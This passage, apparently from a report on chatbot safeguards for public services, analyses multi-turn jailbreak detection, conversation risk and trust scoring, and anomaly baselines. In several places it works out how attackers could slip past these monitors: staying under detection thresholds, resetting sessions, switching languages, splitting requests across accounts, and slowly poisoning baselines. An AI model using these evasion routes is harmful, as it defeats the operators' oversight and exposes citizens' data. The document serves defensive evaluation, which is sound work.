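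GOV.UK Chat couldn't simply run its existing check on each sentence. A call to a large model could easily take longer than writing a sentence, and the delays would add up, whereas SentGuard uses a small model trained on partial answers. Checkers designed for complete answers can also make many mistakes on partial ones. On the SentGuard team's own collection, three such checkers flagged between 45% and 59% of safe answers at some point as the text grew.

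AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock's guardrails. The default mode scans each piece of text before releasing it, while the faster mode sends text immediately and scans it in the background. The faster mode is a poor choice for a public service because inappropriate text can appear before the scan finishes and the guardrails can't mask personal data. In the default mode, pieces are 50 characters long unless the service changes the size, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Larger pieces need fewer checks and give each check more context, but the user waits longer for each one.

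Exact patterns are easier to check in pieces. Frost's software stores a partial match from one piece to the next and withholds the piece that would complete a forbidden pattern. In more than 100,000 test cases, it made the same decisions as software that rescanned all the text each time. But it doesn't check meaning, and the user still sees the earlier pieces, such as the first twelve digits of a 16-digit card number that arrives four digits at a time.

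None of these methods deals well with omissions, which are a common fault in GOV.UK Chat's answers. A sentence about the winter fuel payment may look acceptable until the answer ends without mentioning other income, and by then a streaming chatbot has already shown the misleading sentence. Holding the whole answer until it has been checked is therefore safer for questions about money or legal rights. While users wait, the app could show links to the guidance it has found, since the search finishes before the model starts writing.

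## Tracking the state of a conversation

A crescendo attack can pass every check on questions, documents and answers if each check looks at only one turn (a user's message and the chatbot's reply). State tracking stores a few numbers for each conversation and updates them every turn, so several weak signs of an attack can add up to a strong one.

### Why checks on single turns miss gradual attacks

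*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a failure of turn-by-turn scoring by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, no single turn scores above the alarm threshold, and a score based on the whole history would have crossed a separate threshold. For example, if the alarm threshold is 0.7, a conversation whose turns score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 never sets off the alarm, even though the scores rise with each turn.

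Averaging the scores of individual turns doesn't account for persistence. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, the same as a single such turn.

Single-turn defences work well against some multi-turn attacks but badly against others. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied two such defences to every turn of two kinds of multi-turn attack. Against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the attack together, one of the defences let 86% of attacks succeed on a small Qwen model. Against Tempest, which searches many possible conversations for one that works, neither defence let more than 7% succeed.

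Guardrails that judge each turn separately also tend to react late. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five, and on average these raised the alarm between 0.07 and 0.89 turns after the model first complied with the attacker. *DeepContext* (2026) describes how attackers can hide what they want from such guardrails by switching languages partway through a conversation.

The best argument against tracking state is that a gradual attack usually ends in an answer that is harmful on its own, so checking the drafted answer can stop it. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested WildGuard, a classifier that in this set-up judged only the latest turn, including the draft. With its threshold set to wrongly halt 5% of harmless conversations, between 4% and 24% of attacks generated by a language model succeeded, compared with 35% and 63% in two tests that used prompts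 written by people. Giving another classifier, Llama Guard 3, the earlier turns as well made it worse on five of six test sets, so history seems to help only when the software uses it well.

An answer check can't help against puzzle decomposition, because no single answer is harmful.

### States, thresholds and rules

CivicShield's layer 4 keeps six variables for each conversation.

| Variable | What it records |
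|---|---|
| Topic trajectory | Where the conversation has moved in meaning |
| Risk score, 0 to 1 | Suspicion so far |
| Trust level, 0 to 4 | How much the user is allowed |
| Topic distance | How far the conversation is from the permitted subjects |
| Manipulation count | Signs of manipulation so far |
| Disclosure record | Information the chatbot has already given out |

After each message, the software updates these variables and chooses a state. A risk score above the high threshold (0.7 in the simulation) puts the conversation in the alert state. If the score is lower but above the medium threshold (0.5), the state is elevated monitoring. If the risk is low but the topic distance exceeds its limit, the state is boundary enforcement. Otherwise the chatbot answers normally, within the limits of the user's trust level.

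Patil adds four invariants, rules that must hold whatever the user writes:

- A risk score above the high threshold leads to the alert state.
- The chatbot discloses information only if the user's trust level is high enough for it.
- No sequence of messages reaches classified content without passing through authentication.
- A conversation that strays too far from the permitted subjects goes to boundary enforcement.

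Engineers can prove some security properties of a chatbot that tracks the state of a conversation. The states and the transitions between them are finite, so a program can search every path through them to confirm that none leads to classified content without authentication. That result would hold for any wording an attacker might try.

The same kind of search would find a mistake in the published rules. If a conversation is both high-risk and far off-topic, the first invariant requires the alert state and the fourth requires boundary enforcement, but the conversation can't be in both. The software also checks for medium risk before topic, so it sends a medium-risk, off-topic conversation to elevated monitoring, which breaks the fourth invariant. A clear order of priority would fix both problems.

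However, such a proof takes the variables as given. It can show that a score above 0.7 always leads to the alert state, but not that an attack will score above 0.7, because the score depends on an embedding model's output for each message. Patil acknowledges this and calls the layer "structured safety monitoring" instead of full formal verification. His later statement that the layer makes a conversation's safety properties formally verifiable is too strong.

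The authentication rule can be enforced with or without a classifier. If the classified content sits in a database, ordinary software can block the lookup until the user has signed in, and the proof covers the whole rule. If the content is already in the model's context and a classifier has to recognise it in a draft, the rule is only as reliable as the classifier. A department should therefore prevent the model from accessing sensitive records until the user has authenticated, which is an access limit of the kind layer 1 provides.

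### How the risk score moves

In the simulation, the risk score changes at each turn by

$$\Delta r = 0.4\,d\,\alpha + 0.15\,M + 0.2\,e + 0.03\,m$$

Here $d$ is the drift from the conversation so far and $\alpha$ is the attack score from layer 3. $M$ is 1 if the software detects manipulation in the message and 0 otherwise, $e$ is a score for escalating requests, and $m$ counts past manipulations. The software keeps the total between 0 and 1.

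When the attack score is below 0.1, the software halves any increase in the risk score, which is how Patil models layer 4's dependence on layer 3. When a harmless message has an attack score below 0.05, the risk score falls by 0.03.

The invented conversation below shows the arithmetic for a benefits chatbot, with $e$ running from 0 to 1.

| Turn | What the user does | $d$ | $\alpha$ | $M$ | $e$ | $m$ | Change | Risk score |
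|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about payment dates | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks how the office checks identity | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Asks which checks go wrong most often | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Cites the last answer as permission to go further | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.41 |
| 5 | Presses for a way round a check | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.38 | 0.79 |

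The score can't go below zero, so the first message has no effect. The fifth message raises the score above 0.7, which puts the conversation in the alert state.

Much of the final score comes from detecting manipulation. If the attacker phrased the fourth and fifth messages so that the software detected no manipulation, the score would end at 0.46 and the conversation would stay in the normal state. Drift and attack score add little by themselves. A message with a drift of 0.5 and an attack score of 0.3 adds 0.06, so an attacker would need 12 such messages to pass 0.7, and two harmless messages would cancel out each of these.

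The small weights protect honest users. If a fraud victim's messages each had an attack score of 0.21 and a drift of 0.2, the conversation's score would rise by about 0.017 per message and take 30 messages to reach 0.5. It would get there much sooner if the software mistook the victim's persistence for manipulation or escalation.

Patil is inconsistent about recovery. Against a patient attacker, who asks harmless questions for ten turns and edges towards the target for another fifteen, he relies on risk accumulation "without decay". But his simulation includes the 0.03 recovery, which lets such an attacker offset small increases in the score with harmless messages. Removing the recovery would prevent this, but an honest claimant's score could then only rise during a long conversation. The simulation can't show which version is better, because it contained no long honest conversations.

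### The trust level and the attacker's dilemma

The trust level rises by 0.5 after each harmless turn, up to a maximum of 4, and falls by 2 each time the software detects manipulation. In the conversation above, a user who started at 3 would reach 4 after two messages and drop to 0 by the fifth.

Suppose the software detects manipulation on a share $p$ of an attacker's turns. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 4, trust stays level on average when the gains equal the losses:

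$$0.5(1-p) = 2p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.2$$

An attacker whom the software catches on fewer than 20% of turns gains trust over time. At exactly 20%, one detected attempt lowers the level from 4 to 2 and four harmless messages bring it back to 4, so the trust level alone would not stop the attacker from repeating this cycle indefinitely.

According to Patil's first theorem, trust falls towards zero in hostile conversations. The proof assumes that every turn of an attack is hostile, but most turns in a multi-turn attack can be harmless. If a 12-turn attack contained two hostile messages, software that caught both would have detected manipulation on only 17% of turns.

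The risk score partly makes up for this, because past manipulation still counts towards it. Suppose each attempt adds 0.15 plus 0.03 for every earlier one, and the four harmless messages between attempts take off 0.12 in total. The score then passes 0.5 at the fifth attempt and 0.7 at the sixth. This calculation ignores drift and escalation and assumes an attack score of at least 0.1 for each attempt. Layer 4 would therefore not raise its level of monitoring until the fifth detected attempt.

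The second theorem is the "attacker's dilemma". An attacker who spreads the attack thinly needs many harmless turns to build trust slowly, while one who concentrates it loses trust quickly. Patil concludes that this limits how many turns any attack can last. With his example rates, software that catches half of the hostile turns and never misjudges a harmless one gives a limit of

$$\frac{4}{2 \times 0.5 - 0.5} + \frac{4}{0.5} = 16 \text{ turns}$$

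The trade-off is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish the limit. It calculates the minimum number of turns needed to build trust, then uses that number as a maximum. An attacker could chat harmlessly for 100 turns first. The formula also fails when the software catches 25% or fewer of the hostile turns, because the first denominator is then zero or negative.

It also assumes fixed odds of detection and a single session. An adaptive attacker changes the odds by learning which wording sets off the detector, and Patil concedes that such an attacker may partly get round the limit. An attacker may not need to build trust at all. The single-message XSTest conversations ended with an average trust level of 3.50, which suggests that every conversation started at 3. If so, a new user would have most of the available trust before typing anything.

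The first theorem's claim about speed has a similar problem. Patil states that trust separates hostile from honest conversations within a certain number of turns, about 20 for his example rates at 95% confidence. The last step of the proof holds only if the maximum trust level is at least 43, but it is 4. The step before it supports a limit of about 210 turns, far longer than most conversations.

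Lowering trust faster than raising it is still a sensible precaution. But trust earned through polite conversation is not evidence of the user's identity. A user with zero trust can reach the maximum in eight harmless turns, so the chatbot should require authentication before opening a personal record, whatever the user's trust level.

### Results on multi-turn attacks

In Patil's simulation, layer 4 flagged all 40 crescendo attacks and all 30 slow-drift attacks, in which the topic shifts gradually over 18 to 25 turns. It also flagged 16 of the 20 hybrid attacks, which combine several methods. Together, the four layers blocked every crescendo and slow-drift attack.

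| Attack | Average first detection | Average length | Share of the conversation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Turn 4.8 | 11.6 turns | 41% |
| Slow drift | Turn 11.7 | 20.6 turns | 57% |
| Hybrid | Turn 4.2 | 6.4 turns | 66% |

The harmful request in the crescendo attacks came at turns 9 to 12, so the average detection left several turns to spare.

Yet layer 4 flagged only about two attacks that all the other layers missed, or 0.3% of the 716 adversarial scenarios. Layer 3 on its own flagged at least 75% of the gradual attacks, and layer 5, which uses statistics over whole conversations, flagged 69 of the 70. The 0.3% figure slightly understates layer 4's contribution, because a risk score above 0.5 also turns a layer 3 flag into a block. Even so, the simulation gives little reason to think that the running score finds attacks that the other layers miss.

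Patil scripted the 90 multi-turn attacks, and no chatbot replied to them, so they couldn't adapt to its answers as real crescendo attackers do. They also often set off the manipulation detector, and average trust ended at 0.03 in the crescendo attacks and 0.28 in the slow-drift ones. An attacker who knew the trust rule would instead try to stay under the 20% mark.

Length is another problem, because the harmless conversations lasted 3 to 10 turns, the crescendo attacks 10 to 15 and the slow-drift attacks 18 to 25. A rule that flagged every conversation longer than ten turns would have caught all the slow-drift attacks and probably most of the crescendo ones, with no false alarms. Mishra and colleagues found the same flaw in CoSafe, a public collection in which every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one.

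Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, measured how large this effect can be. They used the path each conversation took through embedding space to predict which of 7,525 crescendo attacks would succeed, and achieved an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When the researchers cut all conversations to the same length, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

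Conversation length can't explain all of Patil's results. His software detected crescendo attacks at turn 4.8 on average, when many harmless conversations were still going, and the highest risk score in any harmless conversation was 0.276. The slow-drift result is weaker because, on average, the software detected those attacks at a later turn than the longest harmless conversation reached.

Layer 4 flagged one of the 150 harmless conversations, although Patil also writes that all 150 stayed in the normal state. His example of a likely false alarm is a citizen who works through a complicated benefits claim over more than 15 turns and touches on several sensitive subjects. The simulation included no harmless conversation that long.

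### Other ways to add up the evidence

Researchers have recently proposed several other scoring rules and tested them on larger or more realistic collections.

| Source | How the score works | Attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil, layer 4 | Fixed additions, with a small recovery | 70 of 70 gradual attacks flagged | 1 of 150 conversations flagged |
| Corll | Highest single score plus extra for repetition and variety | 90.8% blocked | 1.2% of conversations blocked |
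| Ma and colleagues | Current score plus weighted history | 96.0% to 99.8% failed | 12.4% and 18.8% of single harmless prompts refused |
| Yan and colleagues | Running total above a normal baseline | First alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied | 6.6% to 8.0% of conversations flagged |
| Mishra and colleagues | Small neural network trained on sequences of signals | About 90% flagged, by choice of threshold | 0.8% of conversations flagged |
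| Zhang and colleagues | Threshold calibrated on sample attacks | 53% to 97% stopped | 5% of conversations halted, by choice of threshold |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems because each team used different attacks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) also points out that some datasets count every attempted jailbreak, while others count only successful ones.

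Corll's rule is the simplest. It starts with the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match an attack pattern, plus 0.15 for each further type of pattern. Steadily rising scores add 0.2, and near-identical messages add 0.7. The software blocks when the total reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same pattern give a total of 0.95, whereas their weighted average would be 0.5.

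The rule also had the most realistic test of false alarms, on 10,000 real ChatGPT conversations. But it detected none of the crescendo-style attacks in a separate collection. Their innocuous wording matched no pattern, so their scores were all zero and no formula for combining them could have revealed an attack. CivicShield also depends on the scores it receives. If an attacker switches to a language that layer 3 handles badly, the attack score could fall below 0.05, and the risk score would then fall while the attack continued.

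Yan and colleagues use CUSUM, a standard method for detecting when a series of measurements has shifted:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

$\Lambda_t$ is the evidence of an attack at turn $t$, and $\kappa$ is the average evidence in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero in an ordinary conversation of any length and rises when the evidence stays above $\kappa$. This is a better form of recovery than a fixed 0.03 because a department could measure $\kappa$ on its own users. However, this system gets its evidence from the internal activity of an open model, so a department that rents a closed model could copy the formula but would need another source for $\Lambda_t$.

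Mishra and colleagues tested the rule most similar to CivicShield's, a hand-weighted sum of signals, on conversations of equal length. Its AUROC was only 0.598, and at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks it flagged two-thirds of harmless conversations. Nearly all of the errors came from one of the three attack families, in which users piece together facts about a person, because the sum counted names in harmless chats about historical figures as sensitive disclosures. It was almost perfect on the other two families. Hand-set weights can therefore work well, but they can also flag harmless conversations when their topic produces one of the signals.

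The trained network reached 0.993 on the same test, but its performance depends on whether its training data included the kind of attack being tested. Versions trained on four attack families and tested on a fifth had an average AUROC of about 0.65.

GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, perfectly separated attacks from harmless conversations when given the full transcripts. Mishra and colleagues rule it out because of cost (about $0.0003 per conversation), delay (one to three seconds) and privacy. Cost is hardly an obstacle for a public service, since checking each of GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 questions would have cost less than $5 at that price. The test conversations were synthetic, so the perfect score won't carry over to real ones. Still, a service that already uses a language model to check each question for jailbreaks could give it the whole conversation and compare the results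 before building a scoring system.

Every score needs a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set it using a sample of attacks in which they have marked the first harmful answer. To stop at least 90% of future attacks, they pick the least strict threshold that stops 55 of 60 sample attacks in time. The guarantee holds on average if future attacks come from the same mix as the sample. When the team tested attack strategies missing from the sample, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

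It also gives no guarantee for honest users, since a chatbot could stop every attack by halting every conversation. With false refusals fixed at 5%, at most 12.5% of the machine-generated attacks succeeded, compared with 20% and 47% in the two tests with human-written prompts. Patil's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 were not calibrated in a comparable way.

The designs differ most in what they do after an alarm. Once the system of Ma and colleagues refuses one message, it refuses every later message in the conversation. This denies an attacker a second chance, but if the system wrongly refuses a claimant's third message, she gets no further help in that conversation. The team measured false refusals only on single prompts, so the harm to people in longer conversations is unknown. Mishra and colleagues recommend a gentler sequence that suits a public service better. The chatbot first asks what the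 user is trying to do, then adds confirmations or identity checks, then switches to a stricter model, and ends the session only if the risk persists. They also suggest keeping an alert in place until the risk has stayed low for several turns, so that one polite message doesn't clear it.

### New sessions and remembered users

These scores cover only one conversation, so a user who opens a new one starts with a risk score of zero and, in Patil's simulation, apparently a trust level of 3. By the arithmetic above, an attacker who started a new conversation after every four detected attempts would never raise layer 4's score above 0.5. These resets also help attackers who probe the defences over several sessions, and session isolation does little to stop them.

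Crescendo and echo chamber attacks depend on the chatbot's earlier replies, and starting a new session removes those replies from the model's context. The attacker then has to rebuild that context, though with better knowledge of what to avoid. Puzzle decomposition doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can collect one piece per session and assemble the pieces elsewhere.

A service can't treat new sessions as suspicious, because honest people often open them. GOV.UK Chat, for example, advises users to start a new session when they change the subject.

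The service has to recognise the user to carry a score from one session to the next. This is much easier when users sign in, as they do for GOV.UK Chat, than on an open website, and the same is true of rate limits.

Keeping records about users also has legal consequences. Patil warns that in the United States, records of how people interact with a chatbot may count as a system of records under the Privacy Act of 1974. The agency would then have to assess the effect on privacy and might have to publish a notice describing the records. He recommends storing attack patterns instead of conversations. This reduces the amount of personal data, but a risk score attached to a named citizen is still information about that citizen.

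A lasting score also makes false alarms more harmful. If the software wrongly flags one conversation in 150, as layer 4 did, someone who has 20 conversations a year has roughly a one in eight chance of at least one false flag. At present, that flag would disappear when the session ends, but a lasting score could carry it over from a claimant's question about identity theft to an unrelated question about housing costs. An adviser who used one account to help many clients would collect flags faster than other users.

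A department that needs to keep scores between sessions could limit the harm by storing only the score and its date, deleting them after a few days, and using them to trigger extra checks but never to refuse an answer. Even this limited storage is hard to justify for a chatbot that only restates public guidance, because a successful attacker gains little. It is easier to justify for an assistant that can change payment details, because users have to prove who they are anyway and repeated attempts across sessions may be the first sign of fraud.

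## Detecting unusual behaviour across conversations and users

The layers described so far look for signs of an attack, such as a known phrase, a harmful request or a rising risk score. Anomaly detection measures how far a conversation is from normal use, whether or not it contains any of these signs. It can catch new kinds of attack because its designers need only examples of ordinary conversations to build it. But it will also flag honest people who behave unusually and miss attackers who behave like ordinary users.

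### CivicShield's six features

A baseline summarises normal conversations in a few numbers. Software measures several features of each conversation, such as the number of turns, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature (the standard deviation is how widely the values spread around the mean). It then flags any new conversation with values too far from the mean.

In Patil's full design for layer 5, the features include how often messages arrive, how long they are and which topics they cover. His simulation used six different ones:

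- the average of layer 3's attack score over the conversation
- the highest attack score
- the variance of the attack score, which is high when an attack escalates
- the average drift in meaning per turn
- the curvature of the conversation's path through embedding space, meaning how sharply it changes direction between messages
- the number of turns

If feature $x_i$ has a baseline mean of $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the layer flags a conversation when

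$$x_i > \mu_i + 2\sigma_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Patil's harmless conversations lasted 3 to 10 turns. If every length was equally common, the mean was 6.5 turns and the standard deviation about 2.3, so the layer would flag any conversation of 12 turns or more. It flags only high values, so it would miss a program that sends the same short message in session after session.

Three of this detector's six features are statistics of layer 3's attack score, and two more, drift and curvature, come from the same embeddings that layer 3 uses. An error in how the embedding model represents an attack can therefore affect every feature except the turn count, although Patil writes that the detector works "orthogonally" to layer 3.

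### Why the rule flags so many ordinary conversations

When values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 2.3% of them are more than two standard deviations above the mean. With six independent features, an ordinary conversation has six chances to cross a threshold:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^6 \approx 0.13$$

The rule should therefore flag about 13% of harmless conversations even when it works as designed. In the simulation it flagged 16 of the 150 invented government conversations, or 10.7%. Patil had estimated 2% to 3% beforehand.

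The match is partly luck. The features overlap, which lowers the expected rate, but features that don't follow a bell curve could raise it. In the worst case, almost 20% of a single feature's values can be more than two standard deviations above its mean.

Patil also reports a lower rate of 2.2% across all 720 benign scenarios. That average includes 570 single messages, none of which layer 5 flagged. A single message has no drift, curvature or variance, so most of the features can't trigger a flag. The 10.7% rate is a much better guide to what citizens would experience in real conversations.

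A department could choose the false alarm rate it will accept and set its thresholds to match. With six independent, normally distributed features, setting each threshold 2.9 standard deviations above the mean would flag about 1% of conversations. Setting thresholds from percentiles of real traffic would be safer, because percentiles don't assume a normal distribution. With either method, allowing fewer false alarms would mean missing more attacks.

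Measuring false alarms on the same 150 conversations that set the baseline is bad practice, but it probably has little direct effect on the measured rate. If the features are normally distributed, testing on new conversations from the same source would raise the expected false-alarm rate by only about one percentage point.

A bigger limitation is that the conversations are invented. Patil put security-related messages into 40% of them to test for false alarms, which also raised the baseline for attack scores. Real citizens probably mention security less often, so a baseline built from real traffic would be tighter and a fraud victim would stand out more.

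In Patil's design, a layer 5 flag only adds to the suspicion about a conversation, but in the simulation it seems to have blocked the conversation. The stack blocked 16.8% of HarmBench requests, exactly the share that layer 5 flagged, and none of Patil's stated conditions for a block seems to apply to those single messages. If so, the simulated chatbot would have refused 16 of the 150 ordinary conversations because of this layer.

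### What the layer caught

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo attacks | 40 | 97.5% |
| Slow-drift attacks | 30 | 100% |
| Multi-turn attacks that mix several methods | 20 | 70% |
| Attacks in disguised text | 20 | 35% |
| Direct injections | 40 | 27.5% |
| HarmBench requests | 416 | 16.8% |
| JailbreakBench harmful requests | 100 | 2% |
| Imitations of the two collections | 50 | 18% |
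| Invented government conversations | 150 | 10.7% |
| Benign single messages | 570 | 0% |

The perfect result on slow-drift attacks provides almost no evidence about drift detection, because those attacks were much longer than the harmless conversations. The turn-count threshold can't have been higher than about 14, so length alone was enough to flag all 30 attacks.

Layer 5 flagged one attack out of 716 (0.1%) that all the other layers missed. The published rates imply that it was a HarmBench request, sent as one message. Layer 5 is meant to detect unusual conversations, but it therefore found no multi-turn attack that the others had missed.

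Of the 21 ordinary conversations flagged in the same simulation, at least 15 were flagged only by layer 5. Without layer 5, the stack would have missed one more attack but would not have flagged those conversations. It would also have let through about 70 HarmBench requests that it apparently blocked because of layer 5, but a benefits chatbot could refuse most of those as off-topic.

### Negative selection

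Patil's full design borrows a method from the immune system that he did not simulate. Immune cells called T cells mature in the thymus, where the body destroys most of those that react strongly to its own tissue. Negative selection copies this process in three steps:

1. Software generates many detectors, each of which matches a small range of possible conversations.
2. It tests them on a sample of normal conversations and discards every detector that matches one.
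3. It flags any new conversation that matches a surviving detector.

For example, a detector that flags five questions about the same payment would soon flag an anxious claimant and be removed, while one that flags forty questions about passwords in two minutes would probably be kept.

This method can handle several kinds of normal use at once, such as quick single questions and long benefits enquiries. A mean falls between the two and describes neither well.

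The drawback is that this method needs many detectors. If each one covers a tenth of the range of each of six features, it covers only $0.1^6$ of the possible combinations, so covering all of them takes at least a million detectors. The method would be hopeless on the 384 numbers of an embedding unless they were first reduced to a few features.

The method's guarantee of no false alarms also applies only to the sample, because the method has discarded every detector that would have caused one there. A department still needs to test the remaining detectors on new conversations to find out how often they flag honest people.

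Patil adds an "immune memory" that creates detectors for a new attack after someone confirms it, without retraining the chatbot's model. This could stop repeat attacks quickly, but if someone mistakes a legitimate user's unusual problem for an attack, the resulting detector could keep flagging other people with the same problem. Testing each new detector on normal conversations first would remove the worst ones.

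The response depends on the detector's confidence. At low confidence the system monitors more closely, at medium confidence it activates more defence layers, and at high confidence it ends the session and logs an incident. Ending a session seems too harsh when the only evidence is that the conversation was unusual.

### Baselines that attackers can shift

Normal use changes with tax deadlines and new policies, so a baseline has to be updated. If it learns automatically from traffic, an attacker can slowly poison it with conversations that are slightly unusual but still pass. These raise the mean and widen the standard deviation, so the next conversations can be slightly more unusual. Patil mentions this risk in one sentence and offers no specific defence.

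The damage depends on how much of the traffic the attacker controls. Suppose a share $f$ of all conversations comes from an attacker who always stays right at the threshold for one feature, while the software keeps recalculating the baseline. The threshold then settles at

$$T = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 - 5f}}$$

standard deviations of honest traffic above the honest mean. At 1% of traffic it barely moves, from 2 to 2.05. At 10% it reaches 2.83, and as the share approaches 20% it rises without limit. Poisoning a busy national service would therefore take a lot of traffic, but a small council's chatbot would be much easier to poison.

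A department can cap how much any one account contributes to the baseline and compare each new baseline with an older, fixed one. It should also leave out test traffic. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, developer documentation from February 2026, government departments test the chatbot through a separate web interface, and testers' questions are not typical of the public's.

### Unusual people who aren't attackers

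Patil expects false alarms among people with cognitive disabilities, whose conversations may follow an unusual course, and among second-language speakers. The six features could cause this in several ways. Someone listening through a screen reader may ask for an answer in smaller pieces and reach 12 turns. A second-language speaker may try several wordings of one question, and an English embedding model may place each one somewhere different, which increases drift and curvature. A person in distress may jump from rent arrears to a violent partner to a stolen bank card, which could raise nearly every feature.

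Patil proposes baselines for specific groups, and he would expand the sample of normal use to include conversations from people who use screen readers, voice interfaces and other assistive technology. He aims to wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of legitimate questions from these groups, compared with 3% overall.

Adding disabled users' conversations to one shared baseline is simple, because the service doesn't need to know who is disabled. But the formula above applies to honest users too, so a group that makes up 1% of traffic would have little effect on the mean or the threshold. Negative selection works better for small groups, because a single conversation in the sample is enough to remove a detector.

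Separate baselines would fit each group more closely, but the service would then have to know who belongs to which group. A phone app can usually detect whether a screen reader is on, and software can estimate from the text whether someone is writing in a second language, but there is no comparable way to identify distress. A record that someone is disabled is also sensitive personal data. An attacker could also switch on a screen reader to get looser thresholds.

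Testing these baselines takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the layer flags fewer than 1% of a group's conversations, a department needs about 300 new conversations from that group with no false alarms. If 2% of all conversations involved a screen reader, the department would have to collect about 15,000 to get 300 that did. GOV.UK Chat received about 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks, but fewer conversations, because one conversation can include several questions.

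Recruiting volunteers would be faster, and they could agree to the use of their data. In the meantime, a department could protect every group, including those nobody has thought to measure, by dropping turn count as a feature and never refusing an answer because of an anomaly alone.

### Campaigns across many conversations

CivicShield's six features describe one conversation at a time. A campaign can involve many accounts, each with a conversation that looks ordinary, so detecting it requires comparing conversations.

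The simplest signal is the number of jailbreak attempts per day. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts in the GOV.UK Chat pilots, or 1.9% of all questions. The service later received about 300 questions a day in its first weeks in the app, which would mean about six attempts a day at the same rate. If attempts arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about 2.4, so twenty attempts in a day would stand out clearly, but one extra attempt a day would not.

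Real attempts are probably less evenly spread, because one bored user can make ten in an evening. Counting accounts as well as attempts would help distinguish that user from a group.

Another signal is a burst of nearly identical messages from unrelated accounts. But thousands of pensioners may also send nearly identical questions when the government changes the winter fuel payment, so similarity is most useful among messages another layer has already flagged. Puzzle decomposition, where a harmful request is split into pieces, would remain very hard to detect if the pieces were spread over several accounts, because they look neither suspicious nor alike.

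Patil proposes responding to an attack campaign with a system-level circuit breaker, which reduces the chatbot's capabilities for everyone and increases human oversight. He gives no threshold for triggering it and did not simulate it. Attackers could also trigger it deliberately to degrade the whole service. Disabling only the tool under attack would do less harm to other users.

### Live monitoring at GOV.UK Chat

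DSIT promised in November 2024 that the team would monitor the first pilot and adapt its safeguards. By May 2026, the Government Digital Service had described automated live monitoring that tracks the chatbot's performance and flags possible safety and quality problems for human review.

According to DSIT's record, staff also have an administrative application that highlights malicious use, and they analyse questions and answers in Google's BigQuery. Besides the questions and answers, the system stores details of each language model response for 12 months. When staff find a bad answer, they may be able to see which check let it through. If they discover a new kind of attack, they can search the past year for earlier examples.

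DSIT's privacy notice lists detecting, preventing and investigating malicious use among its reasons for processing data. The code linked to each user's login would make it possible to follow one user across sessions or compare many users. Clearing the history on a phone doesn't immediately remove it from the servers. Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* reports that the notice in force after the public launch also allows government departments to share data with each other to monitor malicious use.

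The government hasn't published the features, thresholds or number of alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring uses a baseline. It may only collect failed guardrail checks. A baseline would give staff more alerts to read, and most of those would probably concern honest users because attacks are rare.

### Privacy and records duties

The US Privacy Act may cover lasting risk scores, but it applies only to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. It could therefore cover an anomaly score filed under a user's login, but would not cover a daily count of failed checks. Patil notes that the duty to assess the effect on privacy comes from a separate law, the E-Government Act of 2002.

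Patil also points out that conversation logs and safety decisions are federal records. An agency can't simply delete them after a week to protect privacy, because it has to follow a retention schedule approved by the National Archives. People may request the logs under the Freedom of Information Act, although he thinks the exemption for law enforcement techniques may protect details of the defences.

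British data protection law requires a legal basis for monitoring. The October 2025 privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat relies on users' consent. The Department for Business and Trade relies instead on its public task for a trial assistant that it also monitors for security threats. Public task seems a better basis for security monitoring, because an attacker can withdraw consent.

Users in Britain can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. These rights can cover what software infers about users, such as an anomaly score, as well as what they typed. For example, Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Chatbot and Webchat* states that the council stores an AI rating of each webchat as positive, neutral or negative.

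British law also gives people the right to contest significant decisions made without human involvement, under rules that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised. Such decisions probably include freezing an account that receives benefit payments, but not declining to repeat public guidance. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers records that public bodies hold, with exemptions for personal data and some security matters.

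The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for processing personal data, collect no more than necessary, and carry out an impact assessment when the risk to people is high. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects more tightly than British law now does. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a department that uses an anomaly score to decide who loses access to a service.

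The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025, including scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. A department that let a chatbot's suspicion score influence a housing claim could come close to breaking that ban. Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with AI. National laws largely determine how long public bodies in member states must keep their logs and who may see them.

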